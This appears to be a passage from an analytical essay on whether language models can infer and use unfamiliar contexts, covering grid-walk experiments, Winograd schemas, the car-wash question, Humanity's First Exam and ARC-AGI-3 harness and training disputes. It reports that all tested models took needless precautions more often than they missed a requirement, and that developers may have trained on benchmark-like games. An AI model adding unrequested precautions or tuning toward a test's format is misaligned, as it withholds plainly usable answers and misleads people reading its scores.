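Arditi switched off some of the model's 1,024 heads and measured its accuracy, which was normally about 90%. Accuracy fell to about 60% without the four strongest copying heads and to about 40% without the top 32, but only to about 85% when he switched off 32 other heads at random. The map-like plots may also have a mundane explanation. Some heads mix each word's vector with that of the previous word, which in this task is always a neighbour. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and got a clear grid in one step. He acknowledges that this mixing cannot fully explain the plots, because those heads work from the first words of the prompt but the grid appears only much later.

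Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that both accounts are partly right. They mixed walks on a grid with walks around a ring of the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal amounts of each, both layouts appeared in the model's vectors, in separate directions. They would have expected pure copying to produce a single blur. They then inserted the model's internal state from the end of a grid prompt into a run on a ring prompt. The predictions shifted almost completely to the grid, including steps that the ring prompt had never contained. That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the grid prompt was so long that it almost certainly contained those steps, and the inserted state could have carried copies of them.

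The mixed view has other support. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) also found signs of both Bayesian updating and copying. Copying from a prompt is a form of adaptation, since no training text contained these walks, but it can only repeat steps that the prompt has shown. Someone who understood the layout could also answer questions that the walk does not answer directly.

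### Having the layout and using it

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked such questions in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. Their prompts gave a random walk, then several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as the second word being two places below the first on the grid. The model then had to complete a new pair. The walk never moves two places at once, so the model cannot get the answer by copying a step from it.

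Lepori and colleagues first tried four open models, whose internal vectors they could inspect. The vectors reflected the layout, but the models got only about 40% of answers right on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so most of the difficulty did not come from the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the layout in the vectors "inert", meaning it is present but has little influence on the answer. Even predicting the next step of the walk became much harder when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply.

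They then tested four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids, even after a walk of 1,500 words. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly once the prompt stated the layout. When asked what structure a walk followed, they usually recognised a grid of the right size, but this is easier than placing every word on it.

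In the Gemini results, the models were far better at using a context they were given than at working one out. This counts against the strongest version of the defenders' case, that varied training gives a model a general ability to infer contexts. A person who read 1,500 random words once would probably fail too. But a person could draw a map and check it, and the reasoning models had room to do something similar in their written reasoning.

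These models were old by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC's unfamiliar games show that a later model could work out rules it hadn't been told and act on them. But Astra had an advantage in the games, because it could try a move and see what happened, whereas a model given a random walk sees only steps it didn't choose.

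## Familiar questions with one detail changed

The random walks gave models an arrangement of words that no text contains. Other tests change one detail of a familiar situation so that the usual answer becomes wrong. A model that fails such a question usually has all the knowledge it needs, so its mistake shows little about which contexts the training data covered. It shows more about whether a small clue can outweigh a strong tendency to give the usual answer.

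### Pronouns that seemed to need common sense

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a replacement for Turing's test that consisted entirely of puzzles about pronouns. They named the puzzles after Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who had used one in 1972. In their first example, a trophy won't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the puzzle is to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

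The pairing defeats many shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. Levesque and colleagues also threw out pairs that word associations could settle. If women stop taking pills because "they were pregnant", the word "pregnant" is enough to show that "they" means the women. In another sentence, they replaced a racecar that zooms past a school bus with a delivery truck, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They thought the remaining puzzles were "Google-proof", since a program with a huge collection of text would still have to work out what was going on.

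This seemed right for some years. The best program at a 2016 contest scored 58%, and nobody won a prize, according to the contest's official page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Researchers then turned to language models. One common method was to replace the pronoun with each candidate and pick the version to which the model gave a higher probability. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy on the standard 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. People had scored about 92% in a 2015 study by David Bender.

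Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, co-wrote the 2022 paper, which concludes that solving the puzzles is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. One of their reasons is that the quality of the test proved hard to check. A puzzle should not be solvable from simple word frequencies, but those frequencies depend on which body of text is used. Another is that a narrow task encourages narrow methods. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever brute-force tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. The November 2019 system had also been trained on tens of thousands of similar puzzles written by crowdworkers,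 which is roughly what Hofstadter had warned about.

These reasons are fair, and some predate the defeat, so they are not just excuses. But the result did refute one claim by Levesque and colleagues. They had called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of a single word could flip the answer in Winograd's own example, about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit. A system fitted to text did learn to flip such answers, whether or not it understood why.

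### What speakers leave out

Walid Saba, who founded a language-technology company, used the trophy sentence in a broader critique, *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (The Gradient, 2021). He argued that speakers all leave out the knowledge they can assume listeners share, so it never appears in the text that machines learn from. He also argued that "big" and "small" occur in the same contexts with equal probability, so statistics cannot distinguish the two versions of the trophy sentence. By his rough calculation, a system would need some 40 million variations to learn to resolve such references.

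By then language models had been solving the trophy puzzles for over a year. They could do so because facts that people rarely state still affect what they write. People rarely write that objects go only into containers larger than themselves, but they often write that they bought a bigger suitcase because their boots wouldn't fit. "Big" and "small" may be equally common overall, but "small" is more common after "we needed another suitcase because this one was too".

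Saba also offered what he called a formal proof that learning and understanding are incompatible. He argued that learning compresses many examples into one general pattern, whereas understanding expands a short remark into everything the speaker left out. This does not follow, because a compressed rule is often what a listener needs to expand the remark. Someone who has learned one rule about sizes from years of packing can use it to fill in what "too big" leaves unsaid.

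Newer tests address his claim more directly, because the answer depends on an unstated fact. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 everyday choices in which something obvious but unmentioned rules out the tempting option. One depends on knowing that a couch, unlike a lamp, is too heavy to carry. In July 2026, ten models chose correctly between 80% and nearly 100% of the time, so they can evidently supply much of what speakers omit. But a question about a car wash showed that some of these correct answers were weaker evidence than they looked.

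### Base 9, shuffled alphabets and small kiwis

Before that question appeared, researchers had spent several years changing the rules of tasks that chatbots did well. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks and altered versions of them. One item asks for 27 + 62 in base 9. The usual answer, 89, is wrong here. These numbers are 25 and 56 in base 10, and their sum, 81, is written as 100 in base 9. GPT-4, the leading model of the time, made few mistakes in base 10 and many more in base 9.

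Another of their tasks was to judge whether a chess opening was legal with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. Moving a knight to f3 is among the most common first moves in ordinary chess, but it is impossible after the swap because no white knight starts within reach of that square. The models again did much worse than on the ordinary version. They did well enough on many of the altered tasks to show some general skill, but a good part of their success had depended on the usual rules.

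In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved analogies between strings of letters at least as well as students did. For example, if "a b c" changes to "a b d", then "r s t" should change to "r s u". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded by testing people and GPT models on similar puzzles with shuffled alphabets. If b and u trade places, b follows t, so "r s t" should change to "r s b". People coped fairly well with such changes, while the scores of GPT-3 and its successors fell sharply. Webb's group answered that the new puzzles required counting along an unfamiliar list, a known weakness of these models, and that GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could write and run a program to do the counting. A model that finds the analogy but miscounts has not failed at analogy, but people can do this counting without a program.

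In the third test, from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. These clauses lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and that of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by about 17.

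All those figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. Li and colleagues' control is a better guide to the models of July 2026. They added an irrelevant clause to their questions about everyday choices, such as a remark about the couch's light grey cover, and it changed the models' accuracy by at most about two percentage points. However, their clauses didn't contain a number that a model could mistakenly subtract, as the kiwi problem does, and that number may be what leads models to the wrong answer.

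### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about somebody who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but the four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking.

Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of the 53 answered the question with "walk". When he asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 never were. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. The models that recommended walking explained that it was quicker and greener, which would have been sensible advice for a trip to a café. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need the car for an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's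 Sonar answered "drive" on the first run because of a strange argument about the energy needed to grow a walker's food. On the next ten runs it gave the same argument but concluded "walk".

Many models still made this mistake after it was publicised. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, of which 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive".

Li and colleagues looked at how the habit and the goal compete. They used seven models whose output probabilities they could read, and computed a score:

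s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car as indispensable, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the car-wash scores fell with distance along nearly the same curve as the coffee-shop scores, only lower:

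s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

Average δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. In six of the seven models this was too little to outweigh a short distance, and their answer changed to "drive" only at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, was correct in that its answer was "drive", but it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9. Its δ of −2.5 lowered that score to about −1.6, or odds of five to one for driving.

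Li and colleagues conclude that the need for the car influences the decision but does not determine it. Bayes' rule also adds up evidence in this way, using log-odds, so the mistake is in the weights rather than the adding. A car wash can't clean a car that is still at home, so the goal should outweigh any distance.

Small changes to the prompt can alter those weights. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times in each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model never answered correctly. Details of the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy to 30%, and an instruction to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%. Jo attributes the effect of this instruction to the model writing down the goal, which makes the need for the car explicit. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured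 Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Sonnet 4.6, found that the instruction produced correct answers in all 100 trials when used on its own, but in only 0% to 30% of trials inside the kind of long prompt that companies use in their products.

### Removing the hidden requirement

"Drive" is the right answer, but a model could give it without taking the car into account, perhaps by choosing the more cautious option in any question of this form. Li and colleagues therefore also consider somebody going to the car wash to buy a gift card. That person should walk, so this case can distinguish a model that understands the first question from one that always answers "drive".

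Winograd schemas had this protection from the start, because a program that ignored the changed word could not score above 50%. The viral question lacked it, but the 100 everyday choices from Li and colleagues have it, since each comes in one version with the hidden requirement and one without. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer to each. The score is the share of cautious answers when the requirement applies minus the share when it doesn't, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that ignores the requirement scores 0.

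| | Cautious answers, requirement applies | Cautious answers, requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Opus 4.6 made no errors in the first column, but it took precautions in 18% of the cases that called for none. All ten models took needless precautions more often than they missed a requirement, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the raters. The human figure somewhat overstates how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which people agreed.

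So the models can infer what a speaker left unsaid, which Saba thought they could not do, but they also infer things the speaker did not imply. They still struggled with problems like the car wash one, in which some object has to be at the destination. The average model missed this requirement 27% of the time. When Li and colleagues asked about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model answered "drive" only 46% of the time.

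Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, report much worse results. Their 1,145 questions describe plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and include numbers that make the questions look like calculation problems. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and rejected the plan in 54.8% of cases, and eight models managed less than 30%. But the researchers built the set by rewriting questions until a strong model failed, and they say it does not estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

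Wu and colleagues' most interesting finding is that models sometimes recognised that a plan was impossible but still helped with it. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 44.0% of cases, more often than it refused, and Opus 4.7 did it in 13.5%. When they took four models' cases of this kind and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly over 90% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. The evidence is convincing for these cases, in which the models had already noticed the problem, but weaker for cases in which a model never raised it.

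They also found that an instruction to check first whether a task is feasible raised scores substantially. But every question in their set contains a trap, so a model that always responded as if there were one would also score higher. When Li and colleagues tested similar instructions on their paired questions, only one of 12 combinations of instruction and model gave a reliable improvement, and it was small. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it slightly worse, because it then reported more conditions where none applied.

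These failures fit step 1 of the critics' argument better than step 2. Step 2 concerns contexts that the training data does not represent, but car washes, spoons and banknotes are familiar. The models have the right context available and don't switch to it when a more common one also fits. Better weighting could in principle correct this without any new kind of learning, and the best models' scores suggest that training has already partly corrected it.

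### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Tests of this kind usually record whether a model gets a question right once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, tests whether a model gets easy questions right every time. It contrasts a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can do, with its floor, the easy things it does reliably. Models in 2026 have helped to prove famous conjectures, so the ceiling is very high.

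The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that anyone could answer without expertise and that would make a failure look absurd. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026.

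By November, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes this as significant progress over six months. When Kelly and colleagues required models to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). The weakest models had a far larger gap between what they got right at least once and what they got right consistently.

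Some of that fall is simple arithmetic. If a model is right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it gets k answers in a row right with probability pᵏ:

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92 and 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85

Those values are close to the range that Kelly and colleagues found for the best models, so the stricter score does not necessarily reveal any further weakness. It expresses a small error rate in a form that matters to someone who relies on the model repeatedly. An assistant that is right 98% of the time on each of 50 simple steps has only a 36% chance of completing them all without an error.

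Repeating a question tests something different from varying it, a distinction that *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows from psychological testing. A good psychological test should give the same result on another day and in another version that measures the same ability. When a model gives different answers to an identical prompt, its output probabilities are split between two answers, and sampling sometimes picks the wrong one. If its answers differ between variants, some irrelevant detail is affecting them.

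In both cases, inconsistency suggests that the model has the ability but does not always use it. Each of the five best models got at least one answer right in every group of exam questions. When a model is right more often than wrong, a simple remedy is to ask it several times and take the majority answer. If GPT-5 really has a 70% chance of getting the car wash question right, the majority of 11 tries would be right 92% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right four times out of ten, the same method would cut the success rate to about 25%. Repetition could not help the 33 models that never answered "drive".

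Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. A model that miscounts steaming mugs has usually understood the question but misread the picture. Most of the remaining errors on the exam are therefore weak evidence of whether models can tell which context applies, though they matter when a situation has to be seen, as it was on Anna's stairs.

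The exam's text questions include 32 that require following rules for symbols while ignoring what the symbols mean, as base-9 sums and shuffled alphabets did. A model that scores 97% gets only about 16 of the 544 questions wrong, so the best models must now be getting many of these 32 right.

### Lapses in people

People make the same kind of mistake. Wunderlich had a survey company ask 10,000 people the car wash question, with two buttons for the answer, and only 71.5% chose "drive", about the same as GPT-5. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The familiar question prompted the usual answer, much as the mention of a short distance prompts a language model to answer "walk".

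A single lapse cannot show that a system lacks understanding, because people make such mistakes too. The pattern of lapses is more informative. Someone who clicks "walk" in an online poll may be bored or in a hurry, and would probably correct the mistake if it mattered. But most of the models that failed the car wash question gave the same wrong answer all ten times and wrote out reasons for it. A popular model can also repeat a mistake to far more people than one careless person would advise.

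People also have chances to correct their mistakes that a one-line question does not give. A driver who sets off for the car wash on foot can notice the mistake when passing the car, or at the latest when arriving without it, and go back.

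## Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Unlike a one-line question, the games let a model act, observe the result and change its approach. The best models scored below 1% in March and between 97% and 100% in November, though the November figures depend on a disputed choice of harness.

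### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet set out the idea behind the games in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Without its technical weightings, his formula for how efficiently a system acquires new skills is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how much a task's final test differs from what the system practised on. A chess program with a library of openings gets less credit for its wins than a newcomer who plays equally well without one.

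A test that compares people with machines on this basis should rely only on knowledge that both can be expected to have. Chollet's tests use what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things pursue goals. The tests contain no words, numbers, or conventions such as green for "go".

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. A simple puzzle might show three pairs of grids. In each pair, the left grid contains several shapes and a single coloured dot in one corner, and the right grid contains only the largest shape, repainted in the colour of the dot. The solver then sees a fourth left grid and must draw its right grid, cell by cell. In the first pair, the largest shape may also be the one nearest the top, so the solver needs the other pairs to work out which rule applies. Every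 puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the next puzzle.

People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle, and people take about five minutes. In a 2020 competition, the winning program tried out combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of those in ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 each. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 by November 2026.

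### A game about paint

In both of those tests, the solver receives all the evidence at the start. One of the makers pointed out in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* that everyday decisions are rarely like this, because each one depends on what happened before. The third test therefore consists of 135 games, 25 of which are public.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The moves vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only covers how to reply. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy.

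The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game code-named cd82. One key turns a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover both effects and then work out how they combine, since the container's angle determines which side gets the paint. A small picture in the top left corner shows the pattern to reproduce, but nothing marks it as the goal. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

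ARC Prize worked to make the games new. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, it treats two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. After the easy first level, random play should almost never win.

### How the score works

For each level that a model completes, the original rule was

level score = min(1, human actions / AI actions)²

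If the human figure is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human figure scores 25%. The squaring penalises players that find a solution by trying everything. Only moves in the game count, so computation between moves doesn't affect the score. Official runs have a limit of five times the human median, so ARC Prize would stop the model in the first example after 50 actions, and it would score nothing for that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so the last level of a six-level game is worth 6/21 of the game's score, or about 29%.

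In March, ARC Prize based the human baseline for each level on the second-best of about ten people. In April, it switched to the median of the people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could rule out the best possible result, and the old baseline was so strict that this choice could largely determine a player's score. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score to 115%, so that a very good result on one level can make up for a slightly poor one on another.

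It put the net effect of these changes at half a percentage point, but they could have a larger effect on the score of a model that finishes many levels. If the second-best person needs 20 actions and the median person needs 30, a model that needs 30 scores 44% by the old standard and 100% by the new one. The scores announced at the launch in March were based on the second-best person, and all later ones are based on the median.

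The claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two people finished each one. In the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that people reliably score above 90%, which is far too high for a typical person. He also took a model's score of 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, but the score depends on both how far a model gets and how many actions it uses.

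### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March, every leading model scored below 1%. The April version of ARC Prize's paper, which uses the median, gives the launch models between 0.1% and 0.5%. The later scores in this table also come from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses to test commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
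| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness keeps only a model's own notes between moves. The provider's harness, built from the developer's features, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize lists one score per model. For the leaders in November, that score must come from the provider's harness, because Faisal reports that the highest score with the standard harness was Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

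Many other models of late 2026 were still poor at the games, including some that did well on the grid puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) in October but 5.8% on the games (ARC-AGI-3). Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games. So a model that is good at finding the rule behind a set of examples can still be bad at gathering the examples for itself.

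### How models failed in spring and succeeded in September

In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common faults, two of which are directly related to context.

One failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never connected the two. In another game, it found the right way to place objects at step 23, but then pursued the wrong goal and tracked a progress bar that did not exist.

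The other was to mistake an unfamiliar game for a classic such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong because of a loose resemblance. The models then wasted moves playing by the wrong rules. GPT-5.5 described one game as possibly Breakout, with bricks at the top and a ball in the middle, when it was about combinations of keys. This is close to what step 2 of the critics' argument predicts, because the models treated a context missing from their training as one that their training had included.

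GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, turned what it saw into compact rules and wrote its plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. ARC Prize quotes "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, the changes to make to two coloured mechanisms. Another note records the turn, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. Opus 5 had begun to do something similar in July, when it translated some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

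Shorthand like this saves space, but it also separates the rule from the examples in which the model observed it. The reasoning models that Lepori and colleagues tested in 2025 could often recognise that a random walk followed a grid, but failed to answer questions that required using the grid's layout. Astra, by contrast, wrote down the layout and used it to plan.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It later added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols moved, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Such comparisons can help a system notice that its view of a situation is wrong, an ability that critics think fitted systems lack. The human testers had no such tools, so this run shows what Astra can do with programs but doesn't support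 a comparison with people.

Without those tools, but with the provider's harness, Astra still beat the median human on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than a median of everyone who tried. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that a model might solve a game but need much more exploration than a person.

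People were still more cost-efficient. The run at the highest setting cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. Action counts also leave out what a player learned before the test, which Chollet's formula includes in the denominator. A person brings years of experience with objects and often with video games, but a model may have practised on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

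### What the harness contributes

The dispute over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but the harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

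OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old material when space runs out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 had reached 30.2% under the official conditions. The 38.3% and 30.2% scores are not comparable because OpenAI used the public games, which are easier. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

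News reports made a similar mistake in September, when they compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. A model with its reasoning turned off has little private reasoning to retain, so a better record of the game so far may account for much of the difference.

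Whether this undermines the result depends on what the harness adds. Some harnesses contain strategies that people wrote after studying the games. A team at Duke University built one around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game. In another game, the score was 0% with and without it. Much of the intelligence in such a system comes from its designers and does not carry over to games they didn't have in mind.

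The provider's harness keeps and summarises what the model has already seen and thought. It contains no advice about games, so any understanding of the rules has to come from the model. A person who forgot their thoughts after each move would also play badly, but that would not show that they could not reason. ARC Prize reasonably replies that a future AGI should manage with its own visible notes, and that comparing companies fairly requires a common harness. It now publishes both scores. Even the lower scores rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, so the choice of harness affects the size of the improvement but does not account for all of it.

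### Training for the format

A more serious worry is that developers may have trained their models on games of this kind. ARC Prize thinks something similar happened, intentionally or not, with its grid puzzles. Once a model has trained on millions of puzzles it generated itself, almost every new puzzle is similar to one in its training data.

ARC Prize tried to make this harder with the games. It had published about ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for every one it kept private, but it released only 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work in different ways, so a model trained on copies of the public ones would still meet unfamiliar mechanics. But a developer could generate a much wider range of games for training, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

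The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised this possibility about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Anthropic had not explained the gain. The best outside evidence came from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is an Anthropic model of the kind that had scored only about 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC's games.

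In one of Ning's puzzles, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making any move, so it must have been drawing on familiarity with similar games. In another, which combined rules in a less usual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, though he could not tell from his test what data Anthropic had used.

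Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game might be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some of ARC's games too, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by less than on ARC-AGI-3. Most likely, part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was general and part was specific to games like ARC's. The comparison used July's models, so it cannot show how much of Astra's later gain was general.

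The results would still be some evidence about step 2 even if the models had practised on similar games. In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, a network trained on enough tasks from one family learned to solve new tasks from that family. If developers trained models on thousands of generated games and the models then mastered private ones, something similar may have happened on a much larger scale. It is unclear how wide this family of games is, but Witness suggests that in July it did not yet include every kind of puzzle game.

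The yearly ARC Prize competition shows how much deliberate preparation can achieve, because entrants may build systems specifically for these tests. The winning systems can run offline. The company Tufa Labs won a small preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions would change the screen and then explored in the hope of finding a win. In the results announced on 4 December 2026, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, finished 1.40 points behind, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for that track.

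On ARC-AGI-2, Chen came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Faisal adds that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, solved 35.69% of the puzzles on the public leaderboard. This network is tiny compared with a modern language model, so solving at least some of these puzzles requires neither a huge network nor training on large amounts of text.

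### Forecasts and closed worlds

In March, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the makers of the test thought the low scores showed how far AI systems were from human-like adaptability. Their paper attributed the scores to the models' dependence on what they already knew. These diagnoses came without dates, but readers could easily have taken them to mean that the games would remain unsolved for years. The leading models passed 97% in about six months. Alberto's July forecast was much closer to what happened. He extended the trend and expected models to master the test by the end of the year. With the standard harness, they had still not done so in early December.

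ARC Prize's expectation about exploration was also wrong. Its forecast that the most useful ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' own products was more accurate, since the provider's harness is roughly an example of this. Its diagnosis that the models depend on knowledge is harder to assess. If the companies trained on many games, they may have brought these games within the models' knowledge without reducing the models' dependence on it.

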